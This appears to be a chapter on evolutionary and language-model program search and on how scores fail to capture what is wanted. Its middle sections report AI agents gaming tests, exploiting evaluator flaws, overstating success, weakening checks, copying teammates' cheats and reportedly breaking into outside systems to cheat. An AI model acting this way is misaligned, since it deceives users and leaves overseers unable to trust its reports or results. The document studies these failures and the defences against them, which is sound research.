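The simplest control is to ask the same model for many programs, without showing it any of the earlier ones, and keep the best. This is the modern form of Minsky's comparison with chance, except that the guesses come from a model that can program.

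Such comparisons need repeated runs. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) tested three evolutionary systems on five tasks with one of OpenAI's smaller models. They ran each system 40 times per task, with 200 rounds per run. On a task about planning data transfers, the system EvoX ranked last on average across runs but first when they compared each system's best run. With only one run per system, they could easily have picked the wrong winner.

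The number of candidates is also a misleading measure of computation. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) found that an evolutionary proposal used between 16,000 and 39,000 tokens, because the prompt includes earlier programs, while a fresh program used 4,000 to 6,000. Comparing equal numbers of candidates therefore gave evolution about six times the computation. The table shows the best evolutionary score divided by the best score from fresh sampling when both used the same number of tokens.

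| Task | Ratio for the three evolutionary systems |
|---|---|
| Placing points in a triangle so that no three form a very small triangle | 1.23 to 1.28 |
| Planning data transfers | 0.99 to 1.05 |
| Packing circles in a square | 1.01 to 1.04 |
| Scheduling database transactions | 1.02 to 1.04 |
| Scheduling work for language models | 1.00 |

One system had a ratio of 5.06 on database transactions before Oved and colleagues checked the programs. Its winning program scheduled 3 of the 300 transactions and skipped the rest, and the evaluator accepted the incomplete schedule. Selection spreads exploits as readily as good ideas, so the 69 best programs in the worst run all used this trick.

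Evolution can still be useful despite the small ratios. On most tasks, fresh sampling had almost stopped improving by the end of the comparison while evolution was still gaining, so a larger budget would probably have widened the gap. Small margins can also matter a great deal in mathematics, where going from 49 multiplications to 48 is a 2% improvement and going from 592 spheres to 593 is less than 0.2%. But on four of these five tasks, most of the score came from the model's ability to write a good program from the description alone. Evolution clearly helped on the triangle problem, where further changes to a good program kept raising its score.

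*RadonBench* (Xu, De Loera and colleagues, 2026) compared five methods, including older kinds of search, on an unsolved problem in geometry. One version asks for 11 points with whole-number coordinates in three dimensions. For every way of dividing the points into two groups, the solid shapes that the groups span must not share any point with whole-number coordinates. Mathematicians know sets of 10 such points but none of 11. An AlphaEvolve-style search found 11 points with only one forbidden shared point. So did a simple local search that moves one point at a time and keeps any change that lowers the count. No method reached zero. The language model brought no visible advantage here, though the tie doesn't show that the two searches are equally efficient, because the methods did not have equal computation or the same region to search.

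*LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (Sander, 2026) describes a system that keeps a single best program instead of an archive. It asks a language model for a complete replacement and adopts the new version if it scores higher. The system broke ten records for packing between 101 and 114 circles of varying size into a square, at a cost of $27.72, but the starting program had already beaten all ten before the model proposed anything. The model's changes raised the total score by about 1%.

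The old records were also weak. The score is the sum of the circles' radii. The record for 102 circles was 5.055, lower than the 5.164 for 101, so adding a tiny circle in a gap in the 101-circle packing would have beaten it. On 26 and 32 circles, the system matched or nearly matched the records but did not beat them. The experiment shows that an inexpensive loop can improve a working program, but it is poor evidence about whether an archive helps.

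### Testing ideas before submitting them

In most of these systems, the model writes each program in a single reply and receives only its score. In Peng and colleagues' system, a language model with tools can run up to ten experiments of its own before it submits a program.

In one bin-packing run, the model generated 400 practice sequences and measured where Best Fit wasted space. Bins with fewer than 20 units left, too little for any item, accounted for 58% of the waste. The model wrote a rule that avoids leaving such gaps and tuned it on the practice sequences. The first program it submitted reduced the excess over the theoretical minimum from 6.6% to 5.4% on hidden sequences.

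Over full runs with three language models, the average excess on the standard sequences was 2.9% to 4.1%. Without the experiments, but with the same archive and islands, it was 5.1% to 5.6%, about the same as OpenEvolve's. The experiments made a run several times as expensive. At equal cost, they still gave better results for bin packing, but on a job-scheduling task the version without them was ahead at first.

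Peng and colleagues also tried to recover 12 scientific formulas from data. The system with experiments recovered 11, and the one without them recovered 6. PySR, an established genetic programming system, recovered 1. They ran each method once per formula, so the exact numbers could change on a rerun, but the gap between 11 and 1 is unlikely to be luck.

Language models have also produced new mathematics without an evolutionary search. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that solved or made progress on 372 problems. *New Math from OpenAI* (Zvi Mowshowitz, October 2026) reported that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (Retraction Watch, October 2026) reported that three of the manuscripts contained a sign error.

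New results therefore don't require an archive or a population of programs. But the release was not a comparison with evolutionary search, and many mathematical problems require a proof, which gives AlphaEvolve no graded score to improve. A model can also reason at length in response to a single prompt, trying ideas and dropping those that fail, so some of the proposing and testing may now happen before it answers.

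## Why a perfect score can miss what was wanted

Becker's search for a program that prints "hi" stopped when a candidate reached the perfect score of 512. That program prints "hi", then "jklmnop", then another 144 bytes. The fitness function compared only the first two characters with the target, and both were correct.

### What the 2013 programs print

*Using Artificial Intelligence to Write Self-Modifying/Improving Programs* gives the code for "hi" without the unused instructions at the end:

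`+[+++++-+>++>++-++++++<<]>++.[+.]`

The first cell starts at 1. Each pass through the first loop adds 5 to it, 2 to the second cell and 7 to a third that the program never uses. After 51 passes the first cell has gained 255 and wraps around to 0, so the loop ends with 102 in the second cell. Two more additions make 104, and the dot prints "h". The second loop, `[+.]`, adds 1 and prints "i". Since the cell isn't 0, the loop repeats and prints "j", "k" and so on up to code 255. The next addition wraps the cell around to 0, which the program prints as its last byte.

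The program would print "hi" and stop if it ended with `+.` instead of `[+.]`. Both versions score 512, so the search did not favor the one without the loop.

This trace assumes that cells wrap at 256 and that the program runs to its end. Neither the article nor the later paper gives the interpreter's instruction limit. The program prints the "i" after about 1,200 instructions and the last byte a few hundred later, so the limit may have cut the output short between the two.

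Becker and Gottschlich give a slightly different program for "hi", in which the first loop adds 6 per pass instead of 5. The cell then always holds an odd number and never reaches 0, so the program would loop forever without printing anything. This is probably a mistake made while simplifying `+++++-+` to a row of plus signs.

The program for "hello" has a similar fault:

`+-+-+>-<[++++>+++++<+<>++]>[-[---.--[[-.++++[+++..].]]]]`

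Its first loop runs 73 times and leaves 108 in the second cell. The rest of the program works on that cell.

| Instructions | Value of the cell when printed | Output |
|---|---|---|
| `-`, then `---.` | 104 | h |
| `--`, then `-.` | 101 | e |
| `++++`, then `+++..` | 108 | ll |
| Second pass through `[+++..]` | 111 | oo |
| Third pass | 114 | rr |
| Fourth pass | 117 | uu |

The loop prints every character twice, which produces the two l's. Each pass advances three characters, from "l" to "o", so the second pass prints the "o" and an extra one. The output begins "helloorruu" and continues until the cell reaches 0 on the 221st pass. The first loop also briefly moves to a cell left of the starting one. Some interpreters treat that as an error and would stop before printing anything, so Becker's must have allowed it.

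The program for "Hi!", which Becker called a favorite, doesn't stop by itself. It prints "Hi!" and then more exclamation marks, each from a new memory cell, until it runs out of memory or reaches the instruction limit.

### Becker's repairs to the score

Becker and Gottschlich added a bonus for output of the right length when the target output was "I love all humans". The bonus is only 0.2% of the perfect score, but the search doesn't stop until a program earns the full score, so a program that prints extra text can no longer end the search.

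The winning program prints exactly 17 characters, apparently by crashing. In the full genome, the instruction that prints the last letter is followed immediately by a `]` with no matching `[`, and some of the 90 instructions after that would print more text. The interpreter keeps a crashed program's output, so a crash in the right place earns the full bonus. An interpreter that checked the brackets first would reject this genome without running it.

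Becker and Gottschlich found that scoring the output wasn't enough to evolve the program that prints "hi", "z" or "bye" depending on the input. To get more variety among the candidates, they added a bonus for using more memory cells and a penalty for using the same print instruction again. The penalty also discourages loops like `[+.]`, which print everything with one instruction.

But a user doesn't care how many memory cells a program uses, and a program can earn the bonus by visiting cells it has no use for. The penalty can also count against a good program, such as Becker's program for "reddit", which prints the "r" and the final "t" with the same instruction. These rules were guesses about what a solution would look like, and they were good enough for this task. But someone who adds such rules to a score has to hope that the search won't find an easy way to satisfy them without producing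 the program that was wanted.

### How many programs fit the same tests

Suppose a program takes four yes-or-no inputs and answers yes or no. There are 2⁴ = 16 possible input combinations, each with two possible answers, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible functions. Ten correct tests, each on a different combination, fix ten of the answers. The other six could still be yes or no, so 2⁶ = 64 functions pass every test, and only one of them is the function the author had in mind.

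A function with four yes-or-no inputs has 16 possible cases. Testing each case halves the number of functions that fit, so it takes all 16 tests to leave a single function. Testing every case is impractical for larger tasks. With 30 yes-or-no inputs there are over a billion cases, and a million tests would leave more than 99.9% of them unchecked.

A search that picked at random among the functions that fit the tests would almost never pick the right one. Real searches do much better because they favor programs that are short or close to earlier candidates. In Abolafia and colleagues' rerun of Becker's method, nearly all the addition programs that passed the search tests were also right on new inputs, presumably because adding is one of the simplest ways to pass those tests. The same preference does harm when a wrong program that passes the tests is simpler than the right one, as in the "remove-char"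 task.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects researchers' accounts of evolved programs and simulated creatures that scored well without doing what was wanted. One concerns GenProg, which uses genetic programming to repair bugs. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory gave it a faulty sorting program and tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg's repaired version always returned an empty list, which passed because it had nothing out of order. The tests didn't check that the output contained the same numbers as the input, which the people who wrote them had presumably taken for granted. In another project, the scoring included a limit on processor time, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever, which uses almost none.

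Specification gaming means earning a high score in a way the score's designer didn't want. Researchers who work on language models usually call it reward hacking. NIST, the US standards agency, applies that term to training that leads a model to an unintended solution with a high reward.

Lehman and colleagues think the most common surprise in their field is probably a gap between what researchers meant to select and what they actually selected. We can't tell from their collection how common it is, because they chose the 32 stories from 90 submissions for how interesting they were. To measure the rate, someone has to check all of a system's successes.

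### GenProg's 55 repaired bugs

GenProg looks for a patch, a change to an existing program, and scores it by the number of tests the patched program passes. At least one of the tests exposes the bug. In 2012 GenProg's developers reported that it had fixed 55 of 105 bugs in large programs, including the interpreter for the web language PHP.

Three years later, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, applied the published patches and checked what the programs did. For 37 of the 55 bugs, the evaluator had mistakenly accepted patches, none of which gave correct output even on the tests that GenProg had used. In libtiff, a library for image files, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only that the program reported no error when it finished, and did not check the image. The test script for PHP was itself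 written in PHP, and GenProg ran it on the patched interpreter, so a patch that broke the interpreter could also crash the test script. The evaluator counted some of those crashes as passes.

That left 18 bugs with at least one patch that passed all the tests, and Qi and colleagues judged the patches correct for only two of them. These failures had a different cause. The patched programs gave the correct output on every test, but the tests covered too little. In a typical case, one test triggered a bug in some feature and no other test used that feature, so a patch could pass by removing the feature. Of the 110 patches that passed all the tests, 104 had the same effect as deleting one piece of code or making a function or the whole program exit early. One left the compression program gzip unable to decompress ordinary files. Another removed a safety check from libtiff, which reopened a security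 hole that let an attacker run code on the user's machine.

Deciding whether a patch is correct can involve judgment, but Qi and colleagues supported each rejection with a test that the patch fails. They also built Kali, a system that can do little except remove code, and compared it with GenProg and the related systems RSRepair and AE. RSRepair uses random search instead of evolution, and AE tries to avoid testing patches that are equivalent to one another.

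| System | Bugs reported fixed | Bugs with a patch that passes all the tests | Bugs with a correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 55 of 105 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 of 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 54 of 105 | 27 | 3 |
| Kali | – | 27 | 3 |

Kali did at least as well as the others, so their more elaborate methods of changing code gave them no advantage on these bugs. Its patches were still of some use, because the code it deleted often showed a programmer exactly where the bug was.

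Better tests ruled out GenProg's bad patches but did not lead it to correct ones. Qi and colleagues corrected the test scripts, added tests that exposed the bad patches, and ran GenProg again. It produced 13 new patches for two of the bugs, all wrong. After they added tests against those too, GenProg produced no patches.

Better tests can reject a wrong program, but the search still has to find a right one, and GenProg's search rarely could. Researchers on another project showed that small changes could correctly repair at least 20 of the 105 bugs, but only three of those repairs were among the changes GenProg could make. Once better tests rejected the wrong patches, the score also gave the search little guidance, as on Minsky's mesas. Most of the bugs came with a single failing test, so a patch either passed that test or scored no better than the original program.

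### Faults in the evaluator

The libtiff and PHP test scripts failed even though the people who wrote them knew what correct output looked like. A complete specification doesn't prevent such failures if the code that checks programs against it has a bug, or if a candidate program can interfere with the check.

Lehman and colleagues describe a search that scored each program by comparing its output with the correct output, stored in text files. After several generations, many clearly broken programs suddenly received perfect scores. One of them had deleted the files, so the fitness function had no correct output to compare against and gave every program a perfect score.

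In another case, programs got past the evaluator without damaging it. Charles Ofria was studying how digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves, cope with frequent mutations. To keep them from simply copying themselves faster, Ofria had the system pause at every mutation, measure the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment, and remove it if it was faster than its parent. Speeds stayed level for a while but then began to rise, because the test environment always supplied the same inputs and organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs. Ofria then varied the inputs to match the normal environment. Organisms evolved that only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their copying, so some passed the test by chance and copied themselves faster later. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying speeds along each line of descent,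 outside the test.

Any mutant that happened to be slow in the test and fast elsewhere left more copies, which made these organisms' behavior in the test a poor guide to their behavior outside it. This happened even though the organisms were unaware of the test.

Another failure came from Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo. In February 2025 it announced a system that uses language models and evolutionary search to speed up kernels, the small programs that do the heavy arithmetic on graphics processors. In *The AI CUDA Engineer*, Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025) reported a median speedup of 1.34 times over 250 tasks, with speedups of up to 381 times on one operation and 147 times on another. They also released about 30,000 kernels, which they described as verified.

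Outside researchers couldn't confirm the speedups. Within days, according to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), the company admitted that its system had exploited a memory flaw in the evaluator, which let some kernels bypass the correctness check. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) describes a similar weakness in KernelBench, the task set Sakana had used. The evaluator computed the correct answer first and left it where the candidate kernel could access it. A kernel that reuses this answer does almost no computation, so it appears extremely fast.

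Other loopholes were in the tasks themselves. In some, the output hardly varies between inputs or is smaller than the rounding errors, so a kernel can skip most of the calculation and still match the expected output. Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran a new version of the system on 200 of the tasks in a follow-up paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*. The average speedup was 3.13 times, but it fell to 1.49 times when they left out the tasks with known flaws.

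They found fake speedups of 50 to 120 times. In an ordinary average over 200 tasks, one kernel with a fake 120-times speedup adds about 0.6, so a handful can account for most of the apparent gain. A median is much less sensitive to such outliers, which may be why the original figure of 1.34 looks modest next to the headline numbers. The system was probably useful, since some speedup remained after the cleanup, but its most impressive results were the most likely to be false.

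The faulty kernels remained a problem for anyone who used the archive. Before comparing speeds on 59 problems, *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) reviewed the fastest kernel listed as correct for each problem. It rejected any kernel that gamed the test or merely called existing library code, then moved on to the next fastest.

### Agents that know what the user wants

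Only the score guided Becker's search. A coding agent, a language model that can edit files and run programs, also gets a written request and can usually explain what it means. So we might expect the agent to notice when a test doesn't match the request, and to follow the request.

*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, includes a 2025 experiment by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. METR gave a model the same task with different additions to the instructions.

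| Addition to the instructions | Attempts that gamed the score |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| A request to stick to the kind of solution the designer had in mind | 95% |
| A request not to cheat | 80% |
| The same request, with the term "reward hack" | 70% |
| A statement that the result will help Alzheimer's research, with a request to avoid shortcuts | 70% |

The differences between the rows may be due to chance, but none of the additions came close to stopping the behavior, so the missing information was not the main cause.

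Training is a more likely explanation. Developers train these models partly by giving them tasks, scoring the results automatically, and strengthening whatever led to high scores. Rogero points out that if a model games a score undetected, training strengthens that behavior too. This is again selection by a fitness function, but it acts on the model's habits instead of on a single program, and the model keeps those habits when it gets a new task.

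Later measurements in Rogero's survey suggest that the problem persisted into 2026. METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to game the tasks in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of a test called MirrorCode. Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, had another model review 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, a set of real software problems. The reviewing model classified 63% of the successful runs as ones where the agent had looked up a known solution instead of working one out. A programmer at work might be right to do that, so this result is better evidence about how far to trust the test scores than about how well the agent would serve a user. But few users would excuse what OpenAI models did in July 2026, when they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and tests, apparently to cheat on the tests they were taking.

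Tests of this kind are full of difficult tasks with automatic scores, so their rates don't apply to ordinary use. The research organization Transluce instead searched records of real programming sessions for agents that overstated their success or weakened the checks on their work. It found many cases of both and rated nearly 2% of the sessions as severe.

It isn't clear whether more capable models game tests more. According to Rogero, Cursor found that they generally do, except among OpenAI's GPT models. The ImpossibleBench benchmark found the same pattern, except among Anthropic's Claude models, but a third evaluation, SpecBench, found that more capable models gamed tests less. A more capable model can find more loopholes but needs them less often, so whether it games tests more may depend on how hard the tasks are.

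### What happens when an agent sees a test being gamed

None of these figures shows directly whether an agent had recognized what the user wanted. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) comes closer, with 17 experiments on about 20,000 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to get past that test. An agent could follow them by submitting correct code that failed, or by reporting the faulty test. Vaid counted an agent as cheating if its code passed.

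When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents into teams with a shared record that showed the code their teammates had submitted and whether the system had accepted it. In the first round, when the record was empty, 33% cheated. Vaid traced the increase to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When agents working alone got that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, and when Vaid removed it from the team instructions, 4 of 68 did.

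Of the agents who saw in the record that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Two explanations are plausible. The record may act as permission, by showing that the system tolerates cheating whatever the instructions say, or it may supply working code for a test that can't be passed without cheating. Vaid has evidence for both. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut cheating from 96% to 68%, although the code shown was the same, so permission matters. But 68% is still high, which suggests that the code matters too. In another experiment, a reviewing model rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them in the record still cheated.

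An agent might also cheat because it takes the faulty test for part of what the user wants. Vaid's experiments offer a way to check this, because some agents saw both the rule and the reason for it, a note in the record admitting that the test was faulty. With the note, cheating fell from 86% to 44% in GPT-4.1 and from 61% to 32% in GPT-5.6 Terra, but only from 95% to 81% in GPT-5.6 Luna, the model Vaid used most. So confusion about the test probably explains part of the cheating in the first two models but little of it in the third. The remaining cases look much more like an agent acting against the user's intent despite having the information to recognize it.

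The agents' written reasoning only partly fits this. Some justified copying earlier work by saying it had been accepted. Another study in Rogero's survey found an explicit justification in 72% of gaming episodes and concluded that models often present an exploit as legitimate problem-solving. Written reasoning can leave out the real causes of a model's behavior, as Vaid notes, so the experiments that changed the record are better evidence than the agents' explanations.

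Claude Opus 5.5 behaved quite differently. It encountered an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test in every one, so it was possible to notice the conflict and handle it as the instructions required. This result doesn't justify ranking the companies, because Vaid tested only one Anthropic model and cites a study in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied such exploits far more often than GPT-5.5.

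Vaid's percentages also come from an unusual situation in which no honest program could pass every test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. In networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see six neighbors' work, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Yet when the same networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

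Cheating has also spread without a planted example. The technology site tbreak describes a case study from September 2026 in which Davide Paglieri and colleagues at Google DeepMind set 100 agents to work on 71 unproved mathematical statements. One agent found a flaw in the program that checked the proofs. Fake solutions spread through the agents' shared library of useful results, reaching every problem still open within 27 minutes. A separate group of agents examined the fakes, messaged the others, refused to continue and filed complaints, although no person had told them that anything was wrong.

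## Ways to state and check what is wanted

Adding a test is the easiest way to rule out a wrong program, provided someone thinks of an input on which it fails. But a person or an existing program has to supply the correct answer for each test.

### Random tests of general properties

A programmer can test a property that should hold for every input, without working out the correct output for each one. QuickCheck, a tool that Koen Claessen and John Hughes released in 2000, generates random inputs and reports any that break the property. For example, a sorting program's output should be in order and contain the same items as its input. GenProg's "repaired" sorting program, which always returned an empty list, would break the second rule on the first non-empty list it received.

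Random inputs also cover cases that people forget. The faulty "remove-char" program works only if the list contains exactly one 1. About 38% of lists of ten random numbers from 1 to 9 meet that condition. If the tests require the program to finish and to print no 1s, its chance of passing all ten tests on ten random lists is about 1 in 14,000.

A property usually captures only part of what is wanted. Reversing a text twice should give back the original, but a program that returns every text unchanged also passes this test. Random inputs also tend to miss rare faults. If a program fails on just one of the 2³² values of a 32-bit number, a million random tests have a 1 in 4,295 chance of finding it.

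Fuzzing feeds a program odd, randomly generated inputs and usually watches for crashes. It can easily miss a logic bug, where the program runs normally but breaks a rule it should follow. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes a trial with 21 known logic bugs in old versions of software such as the database SQLite. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 had to find inputs on which the faulty and repaired versions gave different results. When it tried to prove informally that the code was correct, it found 8 of the bugs from the code alone and all 21 when the researchers also gave it the rule the code was supposed to follow. Fuzzing with the model's help found none from the code alone and one with the rule.

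Stating the rule clearly helped, but the researchers supplied the exact rule that the code broke, which also gave the model a strong hint about where to look. A team that wrote down all its rules in advance would gain less from each one. Newer models could also recall most of the bugs disclosed through 2024. That may have raised the scores, but it doesn't explain the gap between scores with and without the rule, because the same model was used for both.

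### Held-out tests and how they wear out

Held-out tests catch programs that fit the search tests too closely, as they did with all 21 "remove-char" programs in the rerun of Becker's method. But they can't catch a mistake that both sets of tests share, such as a requirement that the tests' author left out.

MirrorCode, a benchmark by METR and the research group Epoch AI, checks whole programs with hidden tests. An agent has to rebuild one of 25 existing programs without seeing its code, and the new version must give exactly the same output as the original. The tests are easy to produce because the original program supplies the correct answers. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that the leading model, Claude Opus 4.7, had a solve rate of 56%. Failed attempts typically still passed at least 90% of the tests, so an incorrect program can still score high.

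A held-out set loses its value with repeated use. Suppose it consists of 100 yes-or-no questions, and a researcher tries 1,000 programs that answer at random. The programs average 50 correct answers, but the best will get about 66 by luck. On 100 new questions, that program would probably get about 50. Picking the program with the best held-out score makes the held-out questions part of the search.

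A system that receives its exact score can extract all 100 answers one by one, in at most 101 submissions, without solving any of the problems.

Researchers can avoid this by checking the held-out score only once, at the end, or by replacing the tests, though new tests cost money. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues showed in 2015 that a held-out set can also stay useful much longer if researchers see less of it. In their method, researchers see the held-out score only when it differs noticeably from the score on the other data, and even then with random noise added.

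Another weakness of public tests is that their solutions can end up in language models' training data. In February 2026 OpenAI said that SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real software problems, was no longer useful, partly for this reason. The successor described in Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* uses private code from startups and public code with licenses that discourage companies from training on it. But the public solutions are still on the internet, and agents have looked them up during the test.

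### Letting a checker choose the tests

In counterexample-guided synthesis, a checker looks for an input on which the current candidate program fails and passes it back to the search as a new test. Suppose the specification requires a program to return 2x + 1 for every whole number x. The search considers only programs of the form ax + b and starts with one test, that an input of 0 gives 1.

1. The search proposes the simplest line that fits, the constant 1.
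2. The checker finds that this fails for the input 1, where the answer should be 3.
3. The search now has two cases. The case 0 gives 1 requires b = 1, and the case 1 gives 3 requires a + b = 3, so a = 2.
4. The checker finds no input on which 2x + 1 fails, and the search ends.

Two cases are enough here because the search considers only lines. The curve x² + x + 1 also fits both cases. If the search could propose it, the checker would return the input 2, where the curve gives 7 instead of 5.

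Each counterexample is a new input, since the candidate was already right on the earlier ones. A function of four yes-or-no variables has 16 possible inputs, so there can be at most 16 counterexamples before only the right function is left. A few are often enough, because the checker finds inputs that expose a mistake, while many random tests would only cover inputs the candidate already gets right.

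The checker is often a logic solver. It expresses the statement "the candidate fails on some input" as a formula, then looks for values that make the formula true. If it proves that there are none, the program is correct on every input the formula covers. Random testing can also find counterexamples, but finding none does not prove that the program is correct.

This method needs a complete specification, but the specification doesn't have to describe how to compute the answer. It can be a slow program that the user wants to replace with a fast one. The loop still fails if the search can't reach the right program, as was often the case with GenProg.

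### Choosing among programs that fit an example

Few spreadsheet users could write a complete specification, but most can give an example. Sumit Gulwani developed FlashFill at Microsoft, and it became part of Excel 2013. It fills in a column from one or two examples. If a user types "Hopper" next to "Grace Hopper", all the programs in the table fit that example, but they give different results for other names.

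| Program | Grace Hopper | Alan Turing | John von Neumann |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always print "Hopper" | Hopper | Hopper | Hopper |
| Take characters 7 to 12 | Hopper | uring | on Neu |
| Take the second word | Hopper | Turing | von |
| Take the last word | Hopper | Turing | Neumann |
| Take everything after the first space | Hopper | Turing | von Neumann |

FlashFill works in a small language for cutting and joining text, and it keeps track of all the programs in that language that fit the user's example. There are too many to list individually. The output "Hopper" can be built from one or more pieces, and its six letters can be divided in 32 ways. These divisions use only 21 different stretches of letters, so FlashFill stores each stretch once, with the ways of producing it. If there were ten ways to produce each stretch, 210 stored entries would represent 1.6 million programs. When the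 user gives a second example, FlashFill removes the programs that don't fit it.

The tool then ranks the remaining programs and uses the top one. The ranking generally favors copying from the input over printing fixed text, and finding a position by a landmark, such as a space, over counting characters. The first two programs in the table therefore rank low, although they fit the example.

The ranking is a guess about what people usually want. A program that takes everything after the first space gets the surname right for John von Neumann but returns "Stuart Mill" for John Stuart Mill. The user has to check the column and correct any wrong entry, which then serves as a counterexample. Checking is easy with fifty rows but not with fifty thousand, unless the tool points out the rows where its top-ranked programs disagree.

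### Proof

A formal specification states in logic what must be true of a program's behavior, and a proof can establish it for every input without a test run. The eleven-instruction version of Becker's addition program, `,>,[-<+>]<.`, is short enough to prove correct by hand. The loop begins with the two inputs in neighboring cells. Each pass subtracts 1 from the second cell and adds 1 to the first, so the total stays the same, apart from wrapping around at 256. The second cell must eventually reach 0, which ends the loop, and the first cell then holds the total. The specification must allow sums to wrap around, a detail that a few examples can easily leave open.

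A proof covers only the properties in the specification. Suppose the specification for a sorting program requires only that no item in the output be larger than the next. An empty list meets this requirement because it has no items to compare, so GenProg's broken sorting program, which returns one, can be proved correct. Requiring the output to contain the same items as the input fixes this, but the specification still allows a program that tries every order until it finds the right one. For 20 different numbers there are 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders, which could take 77 years to try at a billion per second.

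Each piece of software needs its own specification before anyone can prove anything about it, whereas the rules of mathematics have been settled for centuries. Metz adds in *Cyber Defence* that designers can't anticipate everything that will go wrong once people start using an application.

People use proof assistants such as Lean and Rocq to check proofs that are far too long to check by hand. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, for example, runs to about 17 million lines of Lean. In Lean, a small piece of code called the kernel checks every logical step. Lean has had bugs, but Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that there are versions of the kernel in several programming languages, and the same bug is unlikely to be in all of them. Checking a proof with more than one version matters even more when a program is searching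 for proofs that the checker will accept, as the fake proofs by Google DeepMind's agents showed. A person still has to make sure that the formal statement means what they intended.

### Proofs for 123 libraries

Formal proof used to require too much work for nearly all software. Experts needed 20 person-years to verify seL4, the core of an operating system. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* described a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

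The project avoided much of the work of writing specifications. The libraries came from Google's OSS-Fuzz project, as Smith notes in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026), so they already had fuzz tests. Claude turned these tests into formal specifications and wrote proofs that the code would not crash under stated conditions. Rocq then checked the proofs. They cover 239 entry points into the libraries, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, a news report in Russian.

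The proofs hold for any input of up to 64 MB. The number of possible inputs of that size has more than 150 million digits, so testing could not cover them all. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) gives a typical proof length of about 600,000 lines for a program with 18,000 machine instructions, or 33 lines per instruction. During this work, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One, in an image decoder, appeared only with about 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory.

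The guarantees apply to single-threaded programs for RISC-V processors in a modeled Linux environment, and mainly cover memory errors. An image decoder that turned every picture into a black square could meet such a specification. Claude also proved a stronger result, that the zlib compression code in the Linux kernel follows the published standard for its data format. In that case, people had already agreed on what the code should do and written it down.

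### What Rice's theorem rules out

Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it does what is wanted. His theorem covers any property that some programs have and others lack, provided the property concerns what a program computes rather than what its code looks like.

No checker can always tell whether a program prints "hi" and nothing else. For any program P, someone could build a new program that runs P with its output turned off and then prints "hi". The new program prints "hi" only if P finishes, so the checker could be used to tell whether P finishes. Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program.

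The theorem still allows a proof that a particular program is correct, as with the addition program above. It also allows a checker that sometimes returns "don't know". A synthesis system can use such a checker because it chooses which programs to write and can discard any it can't prove correct. Proposals for programs that change their own code only after proving that the change is an improvement similarly rely on being able to reject unproven changes.

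Rice's theorem also assumes unlimited memory. A BF program with only 30 memory cells must eventually finish or repeat an earlier state, so a checker could in principle determine whether it finishes. But 30 cells can hold about 10⁷² combinations of values, so this rarely helps in practice.

### People who steer a search

Some requirements, such as that code be easy for colleagues to understand, are hard to express as a test or a formula. People can judge finished programs against these requirements, and they can also step in while a search is running.

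In *EvoMaestro*, Liang, He and colleagues (2026) asked eight engineers and researchers to look through a completed run of ShinkaEvolve, an evolutionary system that uses language models. The participants saw plenty of code and scores but struggled to tell which ideas the programs used. An expert on the team, a long-time user of the system, routinely pasted programs into ChatGPT to ask what the idea was.

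Liang and colleagues then built EvoMaestro, an interface that explains the idea behind each program and lets a person suggest a change, merge two programs, ban a line of development, slow the search down or take it step by step. In a study of 12 participants, people understood the run better and with less mental effort with EvoMaestro than with ShinkaEvolve's own interface. The study was small, and people can understand a run better without getting a better program. Still, experts often know things that the score doesn't measure. The mathematicians who worked with AlphaEvolve got much better results on some problems after giving it a hint.

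### Whether a maintainer would merge the change

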